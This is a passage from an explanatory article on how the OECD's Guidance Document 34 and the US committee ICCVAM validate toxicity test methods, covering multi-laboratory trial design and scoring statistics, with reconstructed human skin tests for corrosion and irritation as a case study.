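# How ICCVAM and the OECD Validate Toxicity Test Methods, and What Their Record Implies for AI Tests That Trigger Obligations

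## Why regulators ask for validated toxicity tests, and who validates them

A toxicity test is a procedure for finding out whether a chemical can harm people, animals or the environment. Many current tests involve dosing laboratory animals, while newer ones use cultured cells, reconstructed human tissue or computer models. Government agencies rely on the results when they decide, for instance, whether a pesticide may be sold or what warning a bottle of drain cleaner must carry. Before relying on a new test, they normally want somebody to validate it, which means establishing that its results are consistent and relevant to the harm in question.

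Two bodies have shaped much of this work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, publishes international standard test methods and the main guidance on validating them. In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) brings together the federal agencies that require, run or use toxicity tests. People who want an AI system's test score to trigger a legal duty face a related problem, which toxicologists began working on about three decades earlier.

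### The regulator's problem

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new preservative. Instead of the usual animal study, it sends the agency a negative result from a cell test unfamiliar to the official reviewing it. If the official accepts the result and it is wrong, people get rashes or worse. Rejecting it means the manufacturer has to run an animal study that may add nothing. The official can't repeat the experiment, and the manufacturer chose the test, perhaps already knowing what the result would be.

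The OECD's *Guidance Document No. 34* (2005), usually called GD 34 and now under revision, explains how to validate a test method and get other countries to accept it. It contrasts research laboratories with regulators. In a research laboratory, the people who run a test and use its data know the test well enough to judge what the data are worth. Regulatory officials don't have that familiarity, and validation is a way for others to supply it.

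In GD 34, validation means establishing the reliability and relevance of a test method for a stated purpose. Reliability is how consistently the test gives the same results within a laboratory, between laboratories and over time, when everyone follows the same protocol. Relevance is the extent to which the test correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest and is useful for the stated purpose.

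A test can be reliable without being relevant. Suppose someone proposed to predict skin allergy from a chemical's boiling point. Competent laboratories would get nearly the same figure each time, but it wouldn't show whether the chemical causes skin allergy. The same measurement could be quite informative for a different question, such as how readily workers might breathe in the vapour. This is why the OECD holds that no test method is ever valid "in an absolute sense". It also counts regulatory need as one aspect of relevance, so a laboratory can't settle relevance entirely by itself, because someone has to say what decision the test is for.

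GD 34 uses "validated" in two senses. In the main text, a validated test is both reliable and relevant. In the glossary, a validated test is one whose validation studies are complete, even if it performs too poorly to be accepted. The glossary's word for a test that performs well enough is "valid".

Many older toxicity tests were never formally validated. Regulators accepted them after years of routine use, and the OECD acknowledges that its standard methods are based largely on such tests. New tests are now judged against some of them, so a cell test may have to prove its relevance by agreeing with an unvalidated animal test. The European Commission's roadmap for phasing out animal testing, published in June 2026, treats animal studies as a poorer model of humans than the new methods. Čavoški, Holden and Lee (2026), in *Critical appraisal of the European Commission roadmap towards phasing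 out animal testing*, point out that, if so, judging new methods against animal studies would bring no scientific improvement.

### Data that cross borders

An OECD Test Guideline (TG) is a test method the OECD countries have adopted as an international standard. It is usually less prescriptive than a laboratory's own protocol. The experts who draft it are supposed to separate the steps that a valid result depends on from those they can leave to professional judgement.

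Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules on record-keeping and quality assurance that lets an outsider check how a laboratory carried out a study. A laboratory can follow GLP fully and still use a test that gives no information about the toxic effect in question, such as allergy.

Under Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), an OECD rule dating from 1981, authorities in each member country must accept data from a chemical test done in another member country if the laboratory followed a Test Guideline and GLP. A company can then run one study for many markets, and fewer animals die in repeat experiments.

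MAD also raises the standard of proof. A country that agrees to a Test Guideline gives up the right to reject data from that test, even from laboratories it has never dealt with, whereas an agency that accepts an unfamiliar test only for its own use risks only its own mistakes and can reverse its decision later. Countries therefore need to raise objections before adoption, and a doubt that one agency might have tolerated becomes a reason to delay the guideline for every country.

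The acceptance criteria in GD 34 also call for a method that properly equipped laboratories elsewhere can run, that tolerates small departures from the protocol, and that covers the kinds of chemicals each regulatory programme handles. OECD policy at the time ruled out tests that needed equipment or material from a single source. The OECD's secretariat noted that this would exclude patented methods.

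MAD's guarantee is still fairly narrow. Čavoški and colleagues, legal scholars at the University of Birmingham, stress that it covers the acceptance of data and not of a decision. A regulator can accept a study under MAD and then conclude that it doesn't answer the question about this particular substance.

### Validation, adoption, acceptance and use

The word "approved," as people often apply it to tests, covers four separate events, each with different people in charge.

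| Event | Who decides | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The study's managers and sponsor, with independent reviewers | How reliable and relevant the test is for a stated purpose |
| Adoption as a Test Guideline | OECD member countries, by consensus | That the method is an international standard and MAD covers its data |
| Acceptance by a regulator | Each agency, under its own laws | That results can help meet a particular legal requirement |
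| Actual use | Companies, laboratories and the officials who read their files | Whether anyone runs the test and acts on the answer |

A test on duckweed, a small floating plant of the genus *Lemna*, shows how far apart these can be. An OECD review in 1995 made a toxicity test on water plants a high priority. A panel of experts began work in 1997 and in 1998 and 1999 ran a ring trial, in which many laboratories test the same chemicals under the same protocol. Thirty-seven laboratories in 15 countries tested two chemicals whose effects on duckweed were already well documented. Laboratories estimated the concentration of potassium dichromate that halves the growth of the species *Lemna minor*, and the middle half of their estimates lay between 2 and 4 milligrams per litre. The final report came out in 1999.

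The experts agreed on a guideline only after a meeting in October 2003. The ring trial had taken about two years, and the argument over the text that followed took about four. Some countries objected to the draft's choice of endpoints and to its statistics. According to the OECD, none of the objections concerned validation or peer review, although the trial had no formal peer review. Even after the experts agreed, the OECD left each member country to decide how to use the test in regulation.

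These steps needn't happen in that order, either. When the OECD wrote GD 34, it did not formally require validation and peer review to be complete before a guideline was proposed, though completing them first was common sense. Regulators may accept results from a test that nobody has formally validated, for example to help explain a finding from another study, but the OECD discourages this and wants a written justification. In the European Union, a company can submit data from a validated method that never became a Test Guideline, as part of a wider body of evidence. Čavoški and colleagues complain that people often conflate validation with guideline development, and add that neither guarantees that a regulator will accept the data.

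Adoption is the easiest of the four events to count. Kojima (2025), in *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines*, found that by November 2024 the OECD had 76 guidelines for effects on human health, of which 31 described methods using cells, tissues or chemical reactions instead of live animals. Yet regulatory testing in the EU used more than 15 million animals between 2015 and 2023, almost 40% of them for chemical safety, according to figures that Čavoški and colleagues cite. Part of the reason is a lack of alternatives, since few of the non-animal guidelines deal with systemic toxicity, meaning harm to the body as a whole and not just to the skin or eye. Čavoški and colleagues also blame habit. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, already makes testing on vertebrates a last resort, but they describe a regulatory culture that remains attached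 to animal studies. They base that judgement on case law and their own research among stakeholders.

### How the institutions came about

In the early 1990s there was no agreed way to validate a toxicity test, and individual groups ran studies at their own discretion. According to Kojima, this led to a good deal of waste, because many of the resulting methods were never proposed to the OECD or were abandoned during its review.

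Several bodies were trying to fix the problem at the same time. The European Commission had the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM), at Ispra in Italy. Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had their own centres. In the United States, a 1993 law required the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), to set criteria for validating alternative tests and to recommend a process for getting regulators to accept them. According to ICCVAM's history, the NIEHS director set up ICCVAM in September 1994 as a temporary committee to write the required report. In 1997 the report appeared and ICCVAM became a standing committee.

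By then the proliferation of criteria had become a problem in its own right. In October 1994 the national co-ordinators of the OECD's guideline programme agreed to try to harmonise them, and the OECD's summary of the resulting workshop records their insistence on building from existing proposals "rather than to develop yet another concept". The workshop took place in Solna, Sweden, in 1996. The participants agreed on eight principles, which still underlie most of what validation bodies do:

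- The test needs a rationale, including a clear scientific need and regulatory purpose.
- Its developers should explain how what it measures relates to the toxic effect, and describe its limitations.
- A detailed protocol should be publicly available, with the rules for turning data into a decision.
- Data should show how much results vary within and between laboratories.
- Laboratories should have tried the test on reference chemicals, preferably under code so that nobody knows which is which.
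- Someone should have compared the results with existing toxicity data, including data from the species of concern.
- All the supporting data must be open to review.
- Those data should normally come from work done under GLP.

Agreeing on the principles took less time than writing fuller guidance. The OECD began work on the guidance in 1998 and circulated a draft in late 2001. A conference in Stockholm in March 2002 produced 40 recommendations for changing it. The use of human data and the rules for converting a test's raw output into a prediction of harm were especially contentious. A drafting group of eight experts started again in 2003, and their second version drew so many comments that the secretariat had to ask the national co-ordinators how to proceed. A workshop in Berlin in July 2004 failed to reach consensus on whether the same kind of conversion rule suited every type of test.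 After a last expert meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, that October, the OECD published the guidance as GD 34 in August 2005, nine years after Solna.

Japan's centre, JaCVAM, opened in the same year. According to Kojima, it grew out of a validation study, the country's largest, that the health ministry did not accept. The study evaluated alternatives to animal tests for eye irritation, but it covered only cosmetic ingredients and had no independent peer review. In 2009 the American, European and Japanese bodies joined with Health Canada to co-ordinate their studies and reviews.

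### What ICCVAM can and cannot do

Congress made ICCVAM permanent through the ICCVAM Authorization Act of 2000. The committee reviews new test methods, co-ordinates technical reviews across agencies, gives guidance on validation, and considers petitions from the public. Its main product is the "test recommendation", a report summarizing an expert panel's conclusions about a method. The Secretary of Health and Human Services sends each recommendation to the agencies it concerns, and ICCVAM must publish both the recommendation and the agencies' replies.

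Within 180 days of receiving a recommendation, each agency with a relevant testing programme must review it and notify ICCVAM of its findings in writing. By the same deadline, it must identify any animal test in its own regulations or guidelines that the new method could supplement or replace. Congress set no date by which an agency that agrees with a recommendation must change its testing requirements, and no penalty for a late reply.

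On its face the duty that follows is strong, because the agency "shall adopt" the recommendation unless it finds one of four grounds for refusing. The first three are that the method lacks biological relevance for the agency's regulatory goal, that the data would be less useful than those from the current test, and that the agency doesn't test for that effect or class of chemical. The fourth is that the recommendation is "unacceptable for satisfactorily fulfilling the test needs" of the agency, which is broad enough to cover almost any considered objection. The Act also lets an agency keep final authority over how it incorporates a recommended method.

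ICCVAM evaluates test methods and makes recommendations, but regulatory agencies decide which tests to accept. It cannot order the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to accept a cell test or forbid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ask for an animal test. Anyone may also submit a test method or data directly to an agency without going through ICCVAM. The advisers and decision-makers overlap, because the EPA, the FDA and the other regulators that receive the recommendations are also members of the committee.

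Another provision of the Act matters more for tests that trigger obligations. Before an agency requires, recommends or encourages a new or revised toxicity test, it must ensure that the test "is determined to be valid for its proposed use". This covers new animal tests as well as alternatives to them. Congress did not specify who must make the determination or what evidence is enough, and it did not mention multi-laboratory trials.

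ICCVAM began with 15 agencies and had 18 by 2024, according to its *Biennial Progress Report 2022-2023* (2024). A support centre, NICEATM, does much of its technical work, including organising peer review panels, analysing data and co-ordinating validation studies. Until 2026 NICEATM was an office within NIEHS. On 15 June 2026 NIH announced a new Office of Research Innovation, Validation, and Application (ORIVA), in the office of the NIH director, and NICEATM became one of its two divisions. The other funds research into human-based methods.

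The Act as passed in 2000 made ICCVAM a committee of NIEHS, under NICEATM, so the statute no longer quite matches the organisation chart. In practice ICCVAM has carried on, and it held its annual public forum on 29 and 30 July 2026. According to NIH's *About ORIVA* page, the relocated centre leads validation and scientific support for the committee. The agencies' duty to reply within 180 days does not depend on where the support staff are based.

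## How a multi-laboratory validation study is designed, run and reviewed

Suppose a company has a new cell test for skin irritation that it thinks could replace an animal study. A technician puts a chemical on cultured skin cells, waits an hour and measures what percentage of the cells survive. If half or fewer survive, the chemical counts as an irritant. The company's own results look good, but how much it has to prove depends a good deal on what it means by "replace".

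### Defining the test and its purpose

Under the OECD's procedure in GD 34, the developer first writes down what the test measures, why that measurement is relevant, how to turn it into a classification, and which chemicals the test can't handle. For a skin irritation test that uses cells, the developer explains why cell death in a dish should indicate irritation and how to classify a chemical from the cells' survival figure. Such a test may not work for an oily substance, which may not mix with the watery liquid that the cells live in. The kinds of chemicals and responses for which users can rely on a test make up its applicability domain. For some tests, the domain includes only positive results because the negative ones aren't reliable.

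The developer also has to say what the test will be used for. A screening test gives a quick first result, often used to decide which chemicals to study further. An adjunct test helps scientists interpret other results. A definitive test gives a regulator enough evidence to act without more testing, at least in principle. A replacement test is used instead of an accepted one.

The OECD expects scientific rigour in every case, but the level of assurance it wants depends on how the test will be used. For a replacement test, the study has to show unambiguously that the new test performs at least as well as the old one. The OECD does not require this of a screening test, because a later study can correct its false alarms. The level of assurance also depends on the range of chemicals, the test's track record and how well scientists understand its mechanism. The duckweed trial, for instance, mainly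 had to show that different laboratories got similar results. It hardly needed to establish relevance, because regulators wanted to protect water plants and duckweed is one.

All of this requires case-by-case judgement. GD 34 does not specify how many laboratories or what minimum accuracy each use requires, so two competent groups could design quite different studies for the same test. The OECD's main practical advice is to involve regulators while the study is being designed, since they know what would worry them about the result.

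### The evidence, in seven modules

GD 34 keeps the eight principles from the Solna workshop, with small changes. For example, the OECD now prefers a test with a biological link to the toxic effect over one that only correlates with it, and it treats GLP as an ideal, with any departures explained. Scientists at ECVAM, the European validation centre, had meanwhile proposed sorting the evidence into seven modules, and the OECD included their scheme.

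| Module | What the developer has to show | Principle behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Test definition | What the test measures, why anyone needs it and how to run it | A stated rationale, a link to the toxic effect and a detailed public protocol |
| Within-laboratory reproducibility | One laboratory gets the same answer when it repeats the test | Known variability |
| Transferability | Another laboratory can learn the test | A protocol that outsiders can follow |
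| Between-laboratory reproducibility | Several laboratories get the same answers on the same chemicals | Known variability |
| Predictive capacity | The answers agree with the reference standard, meaning existing animal or human data | Results on reference chemicals, compared with what toxicologists already know about them |
| Applicability domain | Which chemicals the test suits and which it doesn't | Reference chemicals that represent those in actual use |
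| Performance standards | What a similar method must match to qualify for quicker validation | No separate principle |

The two remaining principles, GLP and open data, apply to every module.

Developers can complete the modules in any order. The skin-cell company may already have results on 60 chemicals, which would supply much of the evidence for the module on predictive capacity before a second laboratory runs the test. The company would then need new experiments mainly to find out whether other laboratories can reproduce the results.

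Gathering new data in this way is called prospective validation. In a retrospective validation, reviewers assess existing data, which suits a test with a long history of use. Many validations combine the two. Retrospective validation can be difficult because reviewers need the original protocols and the raw data, and journal articles often omit both. Reviewers also have to decide whether they can pool results from laboratories that ran the test in slightly different ways. Some of the relevant data may be in unpublished reports. The OECD wants independent peer review in every case.

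### Prevalidation and the decision to proceed

Tests that work well in the laboratory that developed them often perform worse elsewhere. The developers may handle the cells in a way they didn't think to write down, or they may have tried only chemicals that suit the test. Prevalidation is a smaller study meant to expose such problems before the main trial. At least one independent laboratory runs the test, and the developers revise the protocol wherever another laboratory misreads it or gets different results.

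During prevalidation, the laboratories also set an acceptable range of results for each control. Each run of the skin-cell test would include two controls, a known irritant and a harmless liquid. If 40% of the cells exposed to the harmless liquid died, something went wrong and the run shouldn't count. Prevalidation also gives a first estimate of how reproducible and accurate the test is.

A main trial is expensive enough to make this worthwhile. *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025) puts the average cost of a validation study at $300,000 to $500,000. It also describes an ICCVAM study in which a seemingly minor difference in procedure made the results irreproducible, and the organisers gave up after spending more than $4 million.

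After prevalidation, the managers can go ahead with the main trial, send the test back for more development, or abandon it. If the results are promising but fall short, they can refine the test and run the main trial in phases. Paragraph 60 of GD 34 also allows a test to go straight to independent assessment, without a formal trial between laboratories, if the prevalidation results, other existing data and any understanding of the mechanism support the view that no further validation work is necessary. Such a test will usually have some evidence from outside the developer's laboratory, because prevalidation normally involves a second laboratory. Toxicologists disagree about how often a formal trial between laboratories is needed.

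Before a test enters the main trial, the OECD asks for a clear definition, a detailed protocol, rules for interpreting the data, and evidence that the test is reproducible within one laboratory and can probably be transferred to others. Tests often arrive before they are ready. In *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34*, Kovatch (2024), the US national co-ordinator for the guideline programme, called the lack of readiness criteria a frequent difficulty in validation studies. Kovatch also asked whether checking readiness could replace some prevalidation steps, and whether transferability was worth studying in both phases.

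The experts revising GD 34 have drafted readiness templates for cell-based tests, computer models and fixed combinations of methods. According to Harrill, a validation body could use them to decide which tests are worth an expensive trial. The revision should be complete in 2027, according to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a session announcement for the 2026 congress of the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro (ESTIV).

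### Choosing the laboratories

A sponsor pays for or oversees the trial and normally appoints a manager or management team to run it. A lead laboratory with experience of the method trains the others. From the start, the team also needs a statistician who understands the biology well enough to notice odd results.

The OECD considers three or four laboratories enough to measure reproducibility in many cases. With too few, nobody can tell an unusual laboratory from an unreliable test. Each extra laboratory adds cost and paperwork, and may require more animals, without necessarily improving the science. Measuring predictive capacity may require even fewer laboratories, because the main question is how the test responds to many different chemicals. Harrill reported that some recent studies of transfer between laboratories had used only two or three.

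The choice of laboratories affects what the trial can show. Four expert laboratories may get excellent agreement from a test that an ordinary contract laboratory would struggle to run. An inexperienced laboratory may make a test look unreliable when its staff only needed better training. The OECD prefers laboratories that have already shown competence with similar methods, and it suggests starting with a few of the chemicals and checking each laboratory's records before continuing.

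Laboratories that can't follow the protocol at that point should drop out. This is sensible, but it also lets the managers make the results look better, because the laboratory they remove may be the one that disagrees with the rest. The OECD therefore generally wants the analysis to include all data from every laboratory, and the managers must document their reasons for rejecting any. The people overseeing the study also shouldn't have a personal or financial stake in the outcome. Conflict-of-interest rules matter most for decisions like whether to remove a laboratory, where either choice can be defended and a manager with shares in the company would have a reason to prefer one.

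### Choosing the chemicals and hiding their names

A developer who has run a test on hundreds of chemicals knows which ones it gets right. If the developer also picks the chemicals for the trial, the test can score well even if every laboratory is honest. GD 34 makes the study's managers responsible for choosing the chemicals. They may delegate the choice to a separate group, and the OECD advises them to include experts from the regulatory agencies that will use the test. This protection is weaker when a company sponsors the study, because the sponsor appoints the manager.

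The chemicals should include some with strong, moderate, weak and no effects, and should resemble those the test will be used on in practice. Detecting a hazard that anyone could predict without a biological test, such as skin burns from an extremely acidic or alkaline chemical, is little evidence that a test works, and the OECD advises against using such chemicals.

Each chemical also needs good reference data. Human data are the most relevant for effects on people, but they are scarce, especially for harmless chemicals, and without those nobody can calculate how often a test gives false positives. Animal data are therefore the usual fallback, so a new test can be scored as wrong for correctly classifying a chemical that the animal study misclassified. The OECD would ideally use chemicals whose reference results are unequivocal, which tends to favour chemicals that are easy to classify.

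The managers then hide the chemicals' names from the laboratories. Preferably, a central store gives each sample a unique code and ships it in packaging that doesn't reveal what it is. A technician who knows that a sample is a well-known irritant may repeat a run that came out negative, or look harder for a reason to reject it. Coding prevents this, but it doesn't make up for a list of chemicals that are easy to classify, since a test will get those right whether or not the samples are coded.

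Coding hazardous chemicals makes them harder to handle safely, because staff don't know what each sample is. One solution in GD 34 is to treat every sample as if it were the most dangerous in the set. Where that wouldn't work, the laboratory keeps a sealed envelope of safety information for each code, which staff open only in an emergency. At the end they return all the envelopes and explain in writing why they opened any.

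### Fixing the rules before seeing the answers

The skin-cell test measures cell survival, and the rule "half or fewer means irritant" turns that measurement into a prediction of irritation. Toxicologists call such a rule a prediction model. A complete one includes its purpose, covers every possible result, gives the formula for converting a result into a prediction, and specifies how accurate the predictions should be.

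The OECD wants the protocol to set the rule for classifying chemicals before the main trial, along with the statistical methods and the amount of disagreement between laboratories that the managers will accept. Suppose the cut-off is 50% cell survival, and the test misses an irritant because 53% of the cells survive. Raising the cut-off to 55% would correct the miss without adding an error, provided no harmless chemical fell between the two cut-offs. But the managers would have fitted the new cut-off to the same chemicals they used to score the test, and it might do worse on others.

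GD 34 allows such changes if the data clearly show that a different rule would predict better and the managers justify the change and describe its effects. The OECD doesn't tell them to test the revised rule on chemicals that weren't used to choose it. That seems a real gap, since readers can see from the documentation that the score is inflated but not by how much.

### Scoring the trial

Once the laboratories have finished, somebody breaks the codes and compares the results with the reference standard. The OECD prefers an independent analysis to one by the participating laboratories. An irritant that the test catches is a true positive (TP) and one that it misses is a false negative (FN). A harmless chemical that it clears is a true negative (TN) and one that it wrongly flags is a false positive (FP). Then:

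$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+TN+FP}\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy gives the harmful and the harmless chemicals equal weight as groups, however many there are of each. If 90% of the chemicals on a list were irritants, a test that classified every chemical as an irritant would have an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

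Reproducibility needs separate measures, which ignore whether the answers are correct:

$$\text{within-laboratory concordance}=\frac{\text{chemicals given the same class in all of a laboratory's runs}}{\text{chemicals tested by that laboratory}}$$

$$\text{between-laboratory concordance}=\frac{\text{chemicals given the same final class by all laboratories}}{\text{chemicals tested by all laboratories}}$$

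In the glossary of GD 34, confusingly, "concordance" on its own means accuracy.

Now imagine that three laboratories each test 24 coded chemicals in three separate runs, or 216 runs in all. According to the reference standard, 16 of the chemicals are irritants and 8 are harmless. A laboratory's final answer on a chemical is the majority of its three runs, and the trial's overall answer is the majority of the three laboratories. The managers have set targets typical of skin and eye tests, 85% concordance within laboratories and 80% between them. These are the invented results:

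| Measure | Count | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 15 of 16 | 94% | 72–99% |
| Specificity | 6 of 8 | 75% | 41–93% |
| Accuracy | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69–96% |
| Within laboratory A | 22 of 24 | 92% | 74–98% |
| Within laboratory B | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69–96% |
| Within laboratory C | 20 of 24 | 83% | 64–93% |
| Between laboratories | 20 of 24 | 83% | 64–93% |

Balanced accuracy is 84%, a little below plain accuracy, because the test does worse on the harmless chemicals and there are fewer of them.

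Whether the test passes depends on how the managers worded the target. Laboratory C falls one chemical short of 85%, so the test fails if every laboratory has to reach the target, but passes with 87.5% if only the average has to. Managers who settled the wording after seeing the results could therefore choose the outcome. The test meets the target for agreement between laboratories, but one more disagreement would lower the result to 19 of 24, or 79%, and the test would fail.

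The intervals in the last column show how little 24 chemicals can establish. They come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions in small samples, where $\hat p$ is the observed proportion, $n$ the number of chemicals and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For agreement between laboratories, $\hat p=20/24$ and $n=24$, which gives 0.787 ± 0.146, or 64% to 93%. The trial is therefore compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere from about two chemicals in three to nine in ten. Even 23 agreements out of 24 would leave the lower limit at 79.8%, so only a perfect score would put the whole interval above the 80% target. If agreement stayed at about 83%, the managers would need to test roughly 550 chemicals to put the whole interval above the target, and nobody is going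 to pay for that. In practice, passing means that the observed score reached the target, and the true rate may well be lower.

A committee chose the 24 chemicals, but the formula also treats them as a random sample of those the test will be used on. The committee's choices can affect the study's result more than anything the laboratories do.

To see how much, suppose that repeated runs on a chemical scatter around its true survival figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A chemical with a true figure of 20% will fall below the 50% cut-off practically every time. With a true figure of 45%, it will fall below in about 73% of runs and above in the other 27%. The chance that three runs agree is then

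$$0.734^3+0.266^3\approx 0.41$$

If the list contains three such borderline chemicals and 21 clear ones, a laboratory can expect a within-laboratory concordance of about 93%. With eight borderline and 16 clear, it can expect about 80%. The first figure meets the 85% target and the second falls short of it, even though the test, protocol and technicians are the same. In the invented trial, replacing the four chemicals that divided the laboratories with four obvious ones would probably raise agreement between laboratories from 83% to 100%.

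This is partly a result of sorting measurements into two categories. Survival figures of 48% and 52% are nearly identical, yet they count as a complete disagreement. The duckweed laboratories compared estimated concentrations, and comparing survival figures in the same way would be fairer to the test. But a regulator deciding whether a bottle needs a warning label still needs a yes or a no, and should know how often that answer would change if the company ran the test again.

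The mix of chemicals also affects how often a positive result is right. In the trial, 15 of the 17 chemicals that the test flagged were irritants, or 88%. If only 100 of every 1,000 chemicals that companies send for testing were irritants, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 94 of them and 225 harmless ones. Only 29% of its positive results would then be right. The OECD warns that accuracy depends heavily on this mix, and notes that nobody can know the true mix precisely.

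### Independent peer review

The managers try to agree on their conclusions with the participants and circulate a draft report to every laboratory. Outside reviewers then judge whether the study supports the proposed use. They should have taken no part in developing or validating the test and have nothing to gain, financially or professionally, from the verdict. A validation body such as ICCVAM, a national agency or the OECD can organise the review panel.

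The reviewers receive the protocol, the reference data, the reasons for choosing each chemical, and the results. The OECD wants data from all studies of the test, successful or not. Otherwise a developer could run several trials and submit only the best. The panel comments on whether the test is accurate and reliable enough for its purpose. It also identifies the kinds of chemicals for which the test looks useful and those on which it hasn't been properly tried. The reviewers don't have to agree, but their report should describe any dissent and the reasons for it.

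Under GD 34, the sponsor approves the panel's recommendations and makes the final decision on whether to treat the test as validated for its purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the conflict-of-interest rules if the sponsor is the company selling the test. The main safeguard is that the panel's report should be public, so regulators can check whether the sponsor's conclusion matches it.

### Submission and the national co-ordinators' decision

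A validated test becomes a Test Guideline only if governments agree to it. Usually a member country proposes the test through its national co-ordinator, the official who represents its regulatory authorities in the guideline programme. The European Commission can also propose a test, as can industry through its advisory committee at the OECD. Proposals are due on 15 November, according to the EU's food safety agency (EFSA, 2025). The OECD's *National co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines programme* explains that the co-ordinators decide which projects to take on and meet once a year, usually in April. A country that misses the deadline may therefore wait an extra year for scientific review to begin.

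If the co-ordinators accept the project, a group of experts helps the lead country draft the guideline and decide how well validated the test is. National experts, industry and animal-protection groups can comment. EFSA describes two rounds of comments, while Kovatch says there can be one to three. Projects typically stay on the work plan for one to three years, according to ICAPO (2026), a council of animal-protection groups that takes part in the programme.

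The co-ordinators then approve the final text or send it back. They work by consensus, so a few countries' objections could hold up the duckweed guideline. Once they approve a text, the OECD's chemicals and biotechnology committee adopts it as a guideline, and the OECD publishes it with the supporting information. Under earlier guidance (OECD, 2009), two further bodies had to endorse a guideline before the OECD's Council adopted it.

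Kovatch points out that once the OECD adopts a guideline, no member country can require a company in another member country to do the test by a different method.

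## Reconstructed human skin for corrosion and irritation

The invented skin-cell test is a simplified version of real ones, which laboratories now use in place of rabbits to test whether a chemical corrodes or irritates skin. The OECD's *In Vitro Skin Corrosion* (2014) defines corrosion as irreversible damage, with visible tissue death through the epidermis (the outer layer) and into the dermis beneath it. Irritation is damage that the skin can reverse, according to the OECD's *In Vitro Skin Irritation* (2020). The rabbit test covered both. A technician left the chemical on the animal's skin for up to four hours, then scored redness and swelling over the next three days.

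### From surviving cells to a hazard class

Manufacturers grow human skin cells until they form a layered epidermis with a tough outer barrier like that of real skin. The barrier matters because many chemicals are harmful only if they get through it. Two commercial products, EPISKIN and EpiDerm, went through most of the early trials. A subsidiary of L'Oréal makes EPISKIN, and the American company MatTek makes EpiDerm.

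According to ICCVAM's *In Vitro Skin Corrosivity Methods* (2002), a technician testing for corrosion puts 50 microlitres of a liquid, or 20 milligrams of a solid, directly on the EPISKIN tissue. Separate pieces get 3 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours of exposure. The technician then adds MTT, a dye that living cells convert into a coloured product, and measures the colour:

$$\text{survival}=100\%\times\frac{\text{colour from the treated tissue}}{\text{colour from tissue given a harmless liquid}}$$

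The hazard class depends on how quickly cell survival falls below 35%. If that takes three minutes, the chemical belongs in the most severe class of corrosives. If it takes one or four hours, the chemical belongs in a less severe class, and if survival stays above 35% throughout, it is classed as non-corrosive. (This cut-off comes from ECVAM's *INVITTOX protocol*. ICCVAM's summary gives it as a 35% *decrease*, which would class far more chemicals as corrosive.) EpiDerm's cut-offs are 50% survival after three minutes and 15% after an hour.

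In the irritation test, the technician rinses the chemical off after 15 minutes and leaves the tissue for another 42 hours, so that it can recover from weak effects while serious ones get worse. The cut-off is 50% cell survival, as in the invented test. Cultured skin has no blood vessels, so it can't redden or swell as a rabbit's does, and the test uses cell death as a proxy for both. Some chemicals act on the dye directly, which makes dead tissue look alive, so laboratories need extra controls to detect them.

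### The corrosion trials of the 1990s

In 1994 the US Department of Transportation accepted a corrosion test on a third skin product, Skin², based on the producer's own data. ECVAM was prevalidating the same product at about that time. Three laboratories tested 50 coded chemicals and identified 64%, 96% and 84% of the corrosive ones. The organisers concluded that the protocol needed a better description and the laboratories needed better training, but that the test was promising enough for a full trial.

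Skin² failed in the full trial of 1996 and 1997. The laboratories used the protocol that the Department of Transportation had accepted, which exposed the tissue for only ten seconds. It produced no false alarms, but it caught only 43% of the corrosive chemicals. In an annex to GD 34, the OECD says this was to be expected from such a short exposure, but the protocol was not changed before the trial.

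EPISKIN did much better. Three laboratories each tested 60 coded chemicals three times, using a different batch of tissue each time. By ICCVAM's count, the test correctly identified 23 of 28 corrosive chemicals (82%) and 27 of 32 non-corrosive ones (84%). The OECD's figures are within a few percentage points of these. EPISKIN exceeded the pass mark, which ECVAM had set at the best result one could hope for given how much the rabbit data vary.

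The OECD and ICCVAM give different impressions of reproducibility. The OECD reported almost 100% agreement between laboratories. ICCVAM reported that 42 of the 60 chemicals (70%) got the same class in all nine runs, and that the runs split almost evenly for five chemicals. Requiring all nine runs to agree is a demanding standard, and the OECD may have been comparing the laboratories' overall results, since it also cites a statistical test that found no important difference between them. ICCVAM's figure is more informative for a company with one chemical to classify.

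The producers of EPISKIN and Skin² took them off the market in 1996 and 1997 for commercial reasons, so for a while nobody could buy the test that ECVAM had validated.

### Catch-up validation and performance standards

To solve this, ECVAM asked whether EpiDerm, which was already on sale, could do the same job with a similar protocol. Liebsch, Traue and colleagues reported the results in *The ECVAM prevalidation study on the use of EpiDerm for skin corrosivity testing* (2000). The team first adapted the protocol using 50 chemicals, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the 60 in the EPISKIN trial. With a single three-minute exposure, EpiDerm produced no false positives but identified only 72% of corrosives, so the team added a one-hour exposure. In the final trial, three laboratories tested coded samples of 24 of the 60 EPISKIN chemicals. With both exposures, sensitivity was 88% and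 specificity 86%. All six runs agreed for 19 of the 24 chemicals.

The OECD calls this catch-up validation. The EPISKIN trial took 540 runs (60 chemicals, three laboratories, three repeats), and the final EpiDerm trial took 144, or 73% fewer. Adapting the protocol took further work, so the overall reduction in work was smaller.

Performance standards turn this shortcut into a rule. A company with a similar product must show three things:

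- The product has the essential components of the validated test, such as a working skin barrier, and the procedure includes the critical steps and quality controls.
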